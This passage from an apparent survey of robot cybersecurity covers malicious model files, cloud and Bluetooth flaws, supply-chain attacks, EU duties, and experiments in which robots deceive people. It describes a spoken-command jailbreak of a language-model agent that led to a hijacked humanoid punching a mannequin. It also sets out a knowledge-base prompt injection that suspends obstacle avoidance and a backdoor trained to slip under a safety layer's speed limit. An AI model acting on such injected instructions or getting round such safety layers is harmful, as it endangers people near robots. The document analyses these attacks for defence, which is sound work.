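Opening a file of model weights can run a program. PyTorch, the software behind many learned policies, traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calls to other functions. The computer carries out these instructions as it opens the file, before the model is used. An attacker can add a harmful call to the file. Unlike a backdoor in the weights, this leaves every weight unchanged, so tests of the model's behaviour would not detect it.

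In 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These were general AI models, so the finding shows that attackers upload malicious models to sharing sites, but not that they have used them against robots.

One remedy is a format such as safetensors, which stores the numbers and a short description of them but no executable code. Another is to keep pickle and restrict what it can call, which PyTorch has done by default since version 2.6. Safetensors is safer because the restriction can fail. In PyTorch versions before 2.6, a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a malicious file run code even when the user had switched the restriction on.

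A safe file format doesn't protect users from code that comes with the weights. Under OpenVLA's instructions, users let the loading program run Python code from the model's repository, because the standard library doesn't include the model's architecture. A builder can read that code once and then load only that version. It also makes sense to open an unfamiliar model first on a computer that holds no keys and has no connection to the robot.

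### Remote access through the maker

The undocumented remote-access service mentioned earlier was in the Unitree Go1, a robot dog on general sale. The NVD entry, CVE-2025-2894, identifies it as CloudSail, a tunneling service. The robot opens the connection itself, so a home router that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop it. Remote access can be useful for repairs, but an owner who doesn't know about it can't switch it off or monitor who uses it.

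The mistake with the Shark vacuum cleaners was entirely in the cloud. Each vacuum had a digital certificate that proved its identity to Amazon's cloud service, which passes messages between the robots and their maker. The maker had never limited each certificate to its own vacuum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, an attacker with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to any other in the same Amazon region, and the receiving vacuum ran them with root access. The service checked each vacuum's identity (authentication) but not what that vacuum was allowed to do (authorisation).

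The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, took over only vacuums he had bought and watched live video from one of them. He also monitored one region for 24 hours and counted the serial numbers of 1,517,605 vacuums, of which 673,816 replied to a probe. He did not hack those vacuums, and a reply doesn't prove that an attack would have worked on every one. But the number is over a hundred times the three makers' combined fleets, and the attacker would have needed only one certificate.

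Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. The researcher reported it on 1 March 2026 and recorded it as fixed on 20 July, about 20 weeks later. The maker could correct the permissions in its cloud account without installing new software on the vacuums, which is one advantage of having so many robots depend on one service. DJI, the drone maker, took weeks to fix a similar flaw that exposed about 6,700 of its Romo vacuums.

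Several makers may also share a cloud service. The window-cleaning robot in *Cybersecurity AI* used a platform called Gizwits. While testing the robot, the researchers used its credentials and received the list of controls for another company's air conditioner. They couldn't repeat this, so it is weak evidence of a lasting flaw. If the flaw was real, a maker with good security could still be exposed by another maker's mistakes on the same platform.

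### When one robot lies to the others

Robots in a fleet share positions, maps and warnings. A hijacked robot still has its valid keys, so the others will accept its messages, including false ones.

Suppose five warehouse robots measure how far along an aisle a pallet stands. Four report 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres, and the fifth, which has been hijacked, reports 30. The average is 14.04 metres, far from the true distance. The median is 10.1 metres, and it stays close to the true distance as long as most of the robots have not been hijacked.

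Agreeing on a decision, such as which robot crosses a junction first, is harder because a lying robot can send different messages to different robots. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that if messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to agree reliably despite *f* liars, so tolerating one liar takes at least four robots. Signed messages make agreement easier because contradictory messages signed by the same robot prove that it lied.

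A hijacked robot might also pretend to be several robots and outvote the rest. Giving each robot its own key makes this difficult. In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015) detected such impostors by the directions from which their radio signals arrived, since messages from one transmitter share the same pattern.

All these methods assume that most robots are uncompromised, and a supply-chain attack can break that assumption. If three of the five warehouse robots install the same malicious update, the attacker can set the median. Running software from different suppliers on different robots would help, but few owners would want to maintain it. Often only one robot is in the aisle, so its data can't be compared with another robot's.

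A fleet can still treat reports differently according to the harm they could do. A robot might slow down whenever another reports a person ahead, but never speed up just because another reports a clear path. A robot that sends false reports could then no longer cause a collision simply by failing to report a person. But it could severely slow the warehouse with false warnings, so the operator would need a way to exclude a robot whose warnings are repeatedly wrong.

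### What the usual defences would have caught

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every package and version in a product. A maker with such a list could have found within minutes which of its robots contained the October release of LiteLLM. The list is useful once someone has announced a problem, but it doesn't reveal an unknown one. It can also miss tools that the maker uses but doesn't ship. The tampered SROS2 package might run only on an engineer's laptop, and Trivy is a scanner that isn't normally part of a robot.

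Signed updates stop outsiders who can't get the maker's signature, but some robots lack this protection. The window cleaner in *Cybersecurity AI* accepted test data as new firmware without checking a signature, and its maker sent out real firmware over an unencrypted connection. Even with signing in place, the LiteLLM attacker didn't need to forge a signature, because the real pipeline did the signing. The company behind LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which leaves attackers one less thing to steal but wouldn't by itself stop someone who can run the pipeline. Requiring two approvals also fails if both approvers' tokens can be stolen in the same way, so at least one approval should require a person to touch a physical device.

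Staged updates limit the damage from a compromised release. A maker with 2,000 robots might send a new version to 100 of them and wait three days before updating the rest. If the malware does something noticeable in that time, the maker can stop the update before it reaches the other 1,900. Malware that shows no signs for a week would still reach all of them. The wait also delays urgent repairs, so makers need a faster route for those, which an attacker may try to use.

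Developers can apply the same idea to the packages they fetch. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", such as refusing any release less than three days old. Site staff or researchers caught both LiteLLM attacks within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided them. A cooldown works only because other people examine new releases first. Developers can also lock each package to an exact version and a cryptographic fingerprint, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* advises. A locked build would not have installed the malicious releases, however long they stayed online.

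Reproducible builds allow a stronger check. The developer sets up the build so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file, which lets anyone rebuild a package and compare it with the published one. In both attacks the public source code was clean and only the published package contained malware, so a rebuilt copy wouldn't have matched. The comparison would have exposed the October release despite its valid signature, if someone had made it before installing the package. It wouldn't expose malicious code in the public source itself.

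The method is much harder to apply to learned models. Training runs many calculations in parallel, and small differences in their order can change the final weights. Checking a supplier's model by repeating its training would also cost about as much as the original training, and the buyer would need all the data.

Locking package versions and waiting before installing new releases are the obvious first steps for a small robot maker, because they cost very little and would have worked against both real attacks.

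### EU duties and dates

Three EU laws turn some of these precautions into legal duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment to one of them, the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | report flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
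| Machinery Regulation | protect safety-related software and data from corruption | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | secure design, component list, security updates | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for listed high-risk uses | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 15, for high-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

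The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, but excludes some that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. It requires manufacturers to check third-party components, including open-source ones, and to provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It also treats a cloud service as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and the product needs it for one of its functions. A flaw like the one in the Shark cloud would therefore count as a flaw in the vacuum.

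The Act's component list only has to cover top-level packages. If a robot maker uses a package that depends on LiteLLM, the list could meet the legal minimum without mentioning LiteLLM.

A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A researcher's private report of a flaw, like the one SharkNinja received in March, wouldn't trigger this duty by itself.

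The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals more directly with moving robots. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any changes to that software, whether legitimate or not. An investigator could use this evidence to tell whether a dangerous movement followed an update, though the Regulation doesn't require manufacturers to use reproducible builds.

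Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only one of these provisions to name attacks on learning. Where appropriate, a high-risk system must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Many robots, probably including ordinary vacuum cleaners, won't count as high-risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk robot that meets that act's requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, if the maker's declaration shows the required level of protection. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation can also overlap, so a builder has to check the amended text for its own type of machine.

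Robots sold before 11 December 2027 don't have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later. The Act's reporting duty still covers these robots, so a maker may have to tell the authorities about an attack on a robot that the Act doesn't require it to repair.

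## Humans: operators, insiders, bystanders and misplaced trust

Even with signed updates and legal duties, people make many decisions themselves, such as whether to approve an update, give a repairer a password or let an unfamiliar robot through the door.

Attackers can reach a robot through people. They might use a fake support call to get an operator to override a stop, log in with a technician's stolen password, or bribe a demonstrator to record bad movements. People can also be the targets, when someone uses a robot to watch, deceive or pressure them. Human safeguards can fail too, for example when a supervisor trusts the robot too much or presses the stop button too late.

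### Is "human" a kind of threat?

One view is that people are only a route to the other four groups of threats, which concern data, algorithms, platforms and ecosystems. A deceived installer who raises a speed limit changes the platform, a bribed demonstrator corrupts the data, and a thief with a supplier's login can send out a malicious update. An engineer examining the robot afterwards might not be able to tell whether an insider or an intruder caused the damage.

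Some attacks work on people while the robot does exactly what its maker intended. For example, an attacker can buy a robot, steer it to a locked door and have it ask to come in. The attack exploits the resident's trust, so no repair to the robot would prevent it. Nor would a repair stop a violent partner from using legitimate access to a household robot to control someone. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) raises this danger for healthcare robots.

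*A Systematic Review on Social Robots in Public Spaces* (Oruma, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues, 2022) lists humans, alongside hardware and software, among the assets that an attacker might exploit, and also includes "social" as one of its four categories of threat.

"Human" is a useful group for attacks that begin with someone's trust or position. An attack that harms a person may belong to another group. Hijacking a robot over Bluetooth to question a child is a platform attack, and a jailbreak that makes a robot hit someone is an algorithm attack. A slow supervisor doesn't belong in the human group either, because a slow response makes attacks from every group worse.

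### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on overtrust. Volunteers followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through.

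All 26 participants followed the robot, including those it had just led on a roundabout route. If they were a random sample, this would be compatible with a true compliance rate as low as about 89%. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports 42 volunteers, most of them students, but that number probably includes smaller follow-up tests. In some trials the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down, yet people still followed its directions in the smoke.

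Only mistakes during the emergency itself made people doubt the robot. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

However, the robot's directions in the main test were plausible, because it pointed to a real exit and a guide robot might know where the fire is. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. An attacker who hijacked a robot in a real fire could exploit people's politeness, but couldn't rely on them believing the smoke was harmless.

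The same group has done most of the follow-up work, and there seems to be no independent replication. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system for further tests, and notes that the effects of the robot's appearance and of people's attitudes to automation remain speculative. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, 2023) reports that in earlier simulations people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. The smoke experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can mislead a person in an emergency, but it only weakly supports the same conclusion for people in a full building.

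### Robots that ask to come in

For *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside locked Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company.

*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar study in Ghent with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that was also controlled remotely. The building housed a research institute whose staff had strict instructions to let nobody into the secured area. The study is close to a replication, with a different robot, country and group of people.

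| Robot | Place | Who met it | Let in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, no disguise | Harvard | individuals | 3 of 16 |
| Wheeled robot, no disguise | Harvard | groups | 10 of 14 |
| Wheeled robot with cookies | Harvard | individuals | 16 of 21 |
| Wheeled robot with cookies | Harvard | groups | 8 of 10 |
| Pepper, no disguise | Ghent | staff | 8 of 20 |
| Pepper with a pizza | Ghent | staff | all of about a dozen |

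The delivery disguise worked in both places, probably because it gave the robot a plausible reason to be there. The pizza was also an excuse for Pepper not to open the door itself. An attacker who hijacked a real delivery robot would not need to add a disguise.

Groups also let the robot in more often than individuals did, partly because any member can open the door. If each person independently had a 3 in 16 chance of helping, a pair would let the robot in 34% of the time and a group of five 65% of the time. Most of the Harvard groups were pairs, yet 71% of the groups let the robot in. This suggests that people also became more willing to help when in company, although 14 groups are too few to be sure.

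In 13 of the 15 trials where people thought the robot might be a bomb, they still let it in. This is the study's most quoted result, but the link between mentioning a bomb and helping was not statistically significant, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked the others why they had refused. The first question is more likely to prompt someone to mention a bomb.

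It's also unclear how much of this is specific to robots. Booth and colleagues mention a 1999 test in which undercover agents followed US airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Security was looser then, but an undisguised robot did much worse than those agents. People hold doors open, and a robot lets an attacker exploit that habit without being there.

### Robots that ask questions

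Wolfert and colleagues left each of five people alone with the robot Pepper, supposedly to evaluate its conversation. A hidden operator steered the small talk towards facts that websites use for password resets. While chatting about how they had travelled there, one participant revealed their first car, age and date of birth. On average, the operator obtained one item of personal information per minute.

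In a third test, Pepper gave four people a list of office chores. All four plugged an unknown USB stick into a laptop, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot what was inside. The stick could have carried malware, so an attacker might gain access to a computer by having the robot make a single request. The tests had four or five participants each, so they show only that such attacks are possible. Wolfert and colleagues point out that people may also have obeyed because the robot seemed to be acting for the experimenter.

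The experiment in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) followed the stages of a confidence trick. The humanoid robot iCub asked participants private questions, gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and then urged them to gamble their winnings. Participants disclosed sensitive information, followed the robot's suggestions and gambled.

People don't do everything a robot asks. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a home robot made odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a flowerpot. People were less willing to comply when they couldn't undo the result. Telling someone a date of birth is also irreversible, but it may not feel that way during a friendly chat.

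A robot can also collect information without asking for it. Neupane and colleagues describe a comparison of how older adults behaved near a camera, a stationary robot and a mobile robot. More of them censored what they said or covered the lens when the device was a plain camera. The suggested reason is that people are unfamiliar with robots, so the difference may shrink as robots become common. Until then, a robot that sends data to outside servers without notice, as the G1 did, may record things that people would have hidden from a camera.

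### Newer robots, same trust

Wang and colleagues showed 176 people a video in which a household health robot told a fictional user to take medication at 4 p.m., but the user remembered 5 p.m. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the user's. Of the 35 who thought someone else had changed the robot's information, 12 still followed the robot. Only one participant suggested a security problem, a weak password.

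In half of the videos, the robot responded to the user's doubt with an explanation and its records, which showed an edit made through a shared family account. The share of viewers who blamed another person's edit rose from about 5% to 35% with this explanation, but the share who followed the robot did not fall significantly. Viewers may have seen little risk in a one-hour difference, and watching a video is easier than deciding about one's own pills.

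*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 80 students searched an outdoor area for coded cubes with a Unitree Go2 robot under hidden control. The robot was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and it either followed the student around and celebrated their finds or stayed apart. Students trusted an attentive robot that searched badly about as much as a robot that searched well. A hijacked robot could therefore do its job poorly without arousing suspicion, provided it seemed friendly. The experiment measured stated trust, though, and the students didn't have to decide whether to obey a harmful request.

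None of these robots used a language model to compose its replies. The closest evidence comes from *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), in which a chatbot gave office security advice, some of it wrong, such as disabling a screen lock. People completed 16 of 30 tasks using its incorrect advice, and some did so even though they distrusted it. A language model could replace the hidden operator in all the experiments above, which would let one attacker run many conversations at once. These studies can't show whether a robot's body would make the model more convincing.

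### Insiders and demonstrators

Insiders can reach the robot without deceiving anyone. In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, Colledanchise (2021) imagines a nurse who teaches a care robot to lift patients in a way that hurts them, and a repairer who replaces a broken arm but also fits the camera with hardware that steals footage. He argues that robots that learn from demonstrations can't detect a malicious purpose behind them.

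DropVLA's attack on the gripper suggests that one bad recording may be enough. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of the recordings will miss a single bad one 90% of the time. Even a reviewer who watches it might not recognise the problem, because the nurse's lift may look competent to anyone but the patient.

Colledanchise proposes placing protective behaviours above anything a user can teach and preventing users from changing them. A limit on lifting force would then apply whatever the nurse had demonstrated. But a limit high enough for heavier patients would still allow lifts that could hurt a frail person, so patients also need a way to complain that doesn't go through the nurse.

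A stolen login turns an outsider into an apparent insider. The robot's log shows the technician's name, so investigators may suspect the wrong person.

### Steering through a bad link

People steer some robots remotely, either all the time or when the robot gets stuck. The operator sees only what arrives over the communication link, so an attacker who controls the link can deceive both the robot and the operator.

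In 2015, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that an attacker could disrupt or take over Raven II, a laboratory surgical robot, by interfering with its connection to the operator. In their tests, people used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs. Delaying or dropping messages made the robot jerky and harder to use, and altering them could take full control from the operator. The team could also trigger the emergency stop. Some operators learned to compensate, but moving blocks is much more forgiving than surgery. The Vision 60, a robot sold for uses outside surgery, had a similar flaw, disclosed in 2026, that let an attacker lock out the real operator.

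Delay alone can make a careful operator dangerous. Suppose the operator moves a gripper towards a cup at a speed proportional to the distance *x* they see on the screen, and the total delay is *τ*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-\tau)$$

The gripper approaches smoothly if *kτ* is below about 0.37. Above that it overshoots, because the operator is still correcting an error that no longer exists. Above *π*/2, or about 1.57, each overshoot is larger than the last. An operator with *k* = 2 per second starts to overshoot at a delay of 0.18 seconds and loses control at 0.79 seconds.

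Real operators adapt by slowing down. With *k* = 0.5, the operator in the example keeps control up to a delay of 3.1 seconds, but the task takes much longer. Adapting is harder when an attacker keeps changing the delay.

Encryption doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can delay messages without reading them. The robot can check a signed timestamp on each command, ignore old commands and slow down when messages arrive late. The attack then interrupts the robot's work instead of causing a loss of control. That is usually acceptable for a delivery robot, but a surgical robot may need someone beside the patient who can take over.

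### How far a robot travels before anyone can stop it

Suppose a supervisor needs 1.2 seconds to notice a hijacked robot's wrong turn and press the stop button. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 metres before it begins to brake. The total distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *b* the braking rate. If the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 0.75 metres, which makes 2.55 metres. A remote supervisor with half a second of total delay adds a further 0.75 metres.

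If the nearest person may be only 1 metre away, the formula limits the robot to about 0.7 metres per second, even with the supervisor in the same room. A supervisor cannot stop a blow from the robot's arm in time, because a hand moving at 1.5 metres per second reaches someone half a metre away in a third of a second.

The 1.2-second figure also depends on the supervisor watching and believing what they see. Someone who trusts the robot may first wonder whether it has a good reason for turning, and the robot travels another 1.5 metres for each second of delay. A person can stop an attack that unfolds over minutes, but not a sudden movement.

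### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Surve and colleagues found that researchers have documented weaknesses in human-robot interaction well, but that practical, validated remedies are scarce.

The evidence on training is indirect and discouraging. The Harvard dormitories had signs at every secure door telling people not to let others in, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. The staff in Ghent also had strict instructions. But neither study compared trained people with untrained ones, so the warnings may have prevented some entries. Booth and colleagues expect people to become more careful once they hear of a real break-in by a robot. A narrower rule might also help, such as requiring authorised robots to open doors with their own credentials and forbidding people to hold doors for them. One group at Harvard asked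 the robot whether it had a swipe card, but let it in without getting a proper answer.

Two-person approval requires two people to agree to an action, such as raising a speed limit. The behaviour of groups at the door suggests that the two should decide separately, though it isn't direct evidence against two-person approval, since there a single person could let the robot in. If each approves 20% of bad requests, two independent approvers let through 4%, but if the second copies the first, the rate stays at 20%. None of these experiments tested formal approval, which the October attack on LiteLLM bypassed with stolen tokens.

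Separating duties means that nobody controls a whole process alone. For example, the person who records demonstrations doesn't approve them, and the person who repairs a robot doesn't do the final inspection. This should make an attack by a lone insider harder, though none of the experiments tested it either. A small care home may not have enough qualified staff to separate duties this way.

Clear signs of a robot's state helped people diagnose a problem more than they helped them act on it. The health robot's explanation made people suspect an edit, but most still took the robot's advice. In the smoke experiment, people followed a robot after hearing that it was broken. A hijacked robot can also display false signs, so a light showing that someone is steering it remotely should run on a circuit that the main computer can't control. People nearby also need to know what to do when the light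 comes on.

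## Attacks that cross the groups, and how strong the evidence is

Attackers can combine weaknesses from different groups when no single weakness lets them control the motors. If the planner can call only safe functions, a jailbreak does little harm unless it leads to root access, which removes those limits. A distant attacker can't exploit a Bluetooth flaw directly, but a hijacked robot can carry the attack into Bluetooth range of other robots.

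### From a spoken sentence to a punch

At the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in 2025, researchers from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, hijacked two robots on stage. Fanatical Futurist's *cascading chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes how they did it:

1. A spoken command exploited a flaw in one robot's language-model agent.
2. The researchers gained full control of that robot, which was online.
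3. The hijacked robot used a short-range wireless link to take over another robot that had no internet connection. This took less than three minutes.
4. On the researchers' order, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

The attack counts as an algorithm attack here because it began with the language model. The best fix, however, is on the platform. If the agent had no permission to run system commands, an attacker who completely jailbroke the model still could not use it to take over the robot's computer.

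The evidence is strongest for the step from speech to full control. In their December 2025 talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu and colleagues described getting root access to a Unitree humanoid with one spoken or typed sentence. heise's *39C3* adds that the robot was a G1 and used ChatGPT to interpret speech. The team combined this attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them reach any G1 connected to the internet, so an attacker wouldn't have to be in the room.

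How the attack spread from one robot to the other is less clear. Fanatical Futurist calls the wireless link NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, so the robots would almost have had to touch. The December talk covered Bluetooth and LoRa, a longer-range radio system, and "near-field" may be a loose translation of "short-range". heise reports that the G1's LoRa remote control had no encryption and very weak authentication, and that Unitree said it could fix this only in its next generation of hardware. Laflamme's later test with two G1 robots also makes such an attack plausible, whichever radio Darknavy used.

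GEEKCON (2025) lists an award to Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu for hijacking robots through "multiple unknown vulnerabilities". The attack may have started with one sentence, but it needed several flaws to succeed. Qu and Xu work for Darknavy, which also organises GEEKCon. The rules forbid contestants from publishing details before the manufacturer has fixed the flaws. This is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the chain worked or how many rehearsals failed.

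A journalist saw part of this attack chain in person. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. The same team needed an hour to take control of a four-legged robot from another maker, Deep Robotics. All this is good evidence that such a chain can work on commercial products, but it comes from one team and includes no success rate.

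### An instruction the owner never sees

The other chain exists only on paper. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja and colleagues modelled a ground robot that sends its camera data to a nearby server, which asks a language model in the cloud for plans. While it is planning, the cloud model can also look things up in outside services. An attack could go as follows:

1. An attacker who controls an outside knowledge base adds an entry claiming that a new site policy suspends obstacle avoidance in one zone.
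2. The cloud model looks up the zone and treats the entry as a real policy.
3. It returns a plan that sends the robot through the zone without avoiding obstacles.
4. The server turns the plan into commands. It has no record of the look-up, because that took place inside the model provider's systems.
5. The robot drives into whatever is in the way.

An attack through the robot's knowledge base is an ecosystem attack if the attacker broke into it, but if anyone can edit the knowledge base, it is an ordinary prompt injection and so an algorithm attack. The robot's owner would receive the same plan either way and couldn't tell which had happened.

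In a simpler chain, a malicious user gives the order directly. Nagaraja and colleagues set out three conditions that must all hold for this attack to succeed: the order gets into the system, the model turns it into an unsafe plan, and nothing stops the plan before the robot moves. An owner has most control over the last condition. In the modelled design, the server checks that a plan has the right format but not that its speeds and destinations are safe, so the only safeguard is the language model's refusal to produce an unsafe plan.

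They support each chain with at least one published attack. That shows the individual steps are realistic, but nobody ran the knowledge-base attack from beginning to end on a robot. They also left out poisoned training data, tampered models and groups of robots, so their analysis could not have predicted that Darknavy's attack would spread from one robot to another.

### What the links multiply to

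A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the extra steps matter. Suppose an attacker wants to install a backdoored model in a particular robot and use it to hurt someone.

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The tampered model reaches the robot | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The backdoor survives the owner's fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| The robot meets the trigger | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| The harmful action gets past the safety layer | 0.2 | 0.008 |

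The attack succeeds 0.8% of the time, assuming that the model always misbehaves when it meets the trigger. A published attack success rate usually measures only that last step. If the published rate were 95%, the total would be 0.76%. Both figures are correct, but the owner needs the total. Some studies, such as the one on INFUSE, measure success after clean fine-tuning and so cover two steps, but they still start with the tampered model installed and the trigger on the table.

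The total also depends on how long the attacker can wait. The model has to arrive and survive fine-tuning only once, but the robot may meet the trigger many times. If 0.5 and 0.2 are the chances in a single week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten weeks is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 \times \big(1 - (1 - 0.5 \times 0.2)^{10}\big) \approx 0.052.$$

That is more than six times the one-week figure. It can never exceed 8%, because the robot has no working backdoor in the other 92% of cases.

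Multiplying is correct if each chance already takes the earlier steps into account:

$$P = P(D)\; P(S \mid D)\; P(T \mid D, S)\; P(A \mid D, S, T)$$

Here *D* is delivery, *S* is survival, *T* is the trigger, and *A* is the action getting past the safety layer. The vertical bar means "given that". Different researchers measure these chances separately, on different robots, and multiplying their results assumes that the steps are independent.

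The steps of an attack may well not be independent. Suppose a fifth of owners are careless. Half of them install the tampered model, and none of them has a working safety layer. The careful owners never install the model, and their safety layers stop everything. The average probabilities are still 0.1 for delivery and 0.2 for getting past the safety layer, but the attack now succeeds 4% of the time, five times as often as before, because every robot that receives the backdoor lacks a working safety layer.

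An attacker can create the same dependence on purpose. Someone who knows the robot's speed limit can train the backdoor to keep the robot below it, which raises the last probability from 0.2 towards 1. Dependence can also help the owner. A trigger that appears often in the robot's daily work would probably have appeared during testing too, and the owner might then have rejected the model.

### The safety layer as the last link

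Any attack that aims to injure someone has to make the robot move, whichever group it starts in. A safety layer is therefore the one defence that can interrupt all such attacks. It does not stop spying or wrong actions that stay within its limits.

The most dependable limits are physical. Feng and colleagues describe ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate from a robot that works alongside people. An arm with motors too weak to exceed those limits will stay within them even if an attacker controls all its software. But a weak robot can't lift much, and a humanoid needs strong legs to walk.

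Software limits are more flexible. Many use a control barrier function, a formula that gives a positive number while the robot is in a safe state and zero at the edge. The safety layer may allow the number to shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In symbols, if *h* is the barrier function and *α* sets how cautious the robot is, every command must satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

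Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. If *d* is the distance between them, then *h* = *d* − 0.5, and the rule limits the robot's approach speed to *α*(*d* − 0.5). If *α* is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and it must stop at 0.5 metres. This works whether the dangerous command comes from a jailbreak, a backdoor or an honest mistake, because the calculation doesn't depend on the command's source.

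The rule does rely on the measured distance, *d*. If an attacker spoofs the distance sensor so that every reading is 1.5 metres too long, the safety layer can apply its formula correctly and still let the robot approach at 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from a person. When the robot touches the person, the sensor still reads 1.5 metres, and the formula allows a speed of 1 metre per second.

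A monitor that checks the position estimate can fail in the same way. Surve and colleagues cite FusionRipper, an attack that used false satellite signals against Baidu's Apollo driving software. It shifted the estimated position sideways by more than 10 metres while the software still reported its status as OK. A safety layer that used that estimate to keep the car in its lane would have steered it out of the lane.

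Running the safety layer on the same computer as the policy is an even greater weakness, because an attacker with root access can switch the layer off. The attacker may only need to slow it down. Surve and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which other programs competed for the processor of a small humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3. Its balance program, which had to run 1,000 times a second, missed its deadlines and the robot fell over. Malware that only kept the processor busy could delay a safety check in the same way.

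Emergency stops have a similar problem. Xuangan Xiao of Darknavy told Yicai that after taking remote control, the attacker bypasses the official controller and commands the motors directly. A stop button on that controller would probably have done nothing. A button that cuts power to the motors through its own circuit would have worked, but a humanoid without power falls, possibly onto the person who pressed it. Stopping the robot upright requires a working computer, preferably one the attacker can't reach.

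Robots also need to stop when they no longer receive commands. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that jamming the wireless link can leave a robot without a fail-safe repeating its last command indefinitely. An onboard timer that triggers a stop would reduce this attack to a nuisance.

The table compares two ways of building a safety layer. The entries follow from how the attacks work and aren't test results.

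| Attack | On the main computer, with the policy's sensors | On a separate controller, with its own sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that asks for a fast, dangerous movement | holds | holds |
| Spoofed distance sensor | fails | holds, unless the attacker spoofs both sensors |
| Root access to the main computer | fails | holds, if the main computer can't change the limits |
| Malicious update from the maker | fails | fails if the same update can rewrite the controller |
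| Deceived installer who raises the limits | fails | fails |
| Slow, gentle but wrong action | no protection | no protection |

A separate controller therefore protects considerably better against three of the five groups, but it adds cost and weight, and someone still has to set its limits correctly. In the invented chain, the 0.2 is realistic only if the attacker can't reach the safety layer by the same route as the model.

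### What researchers have tested, and where

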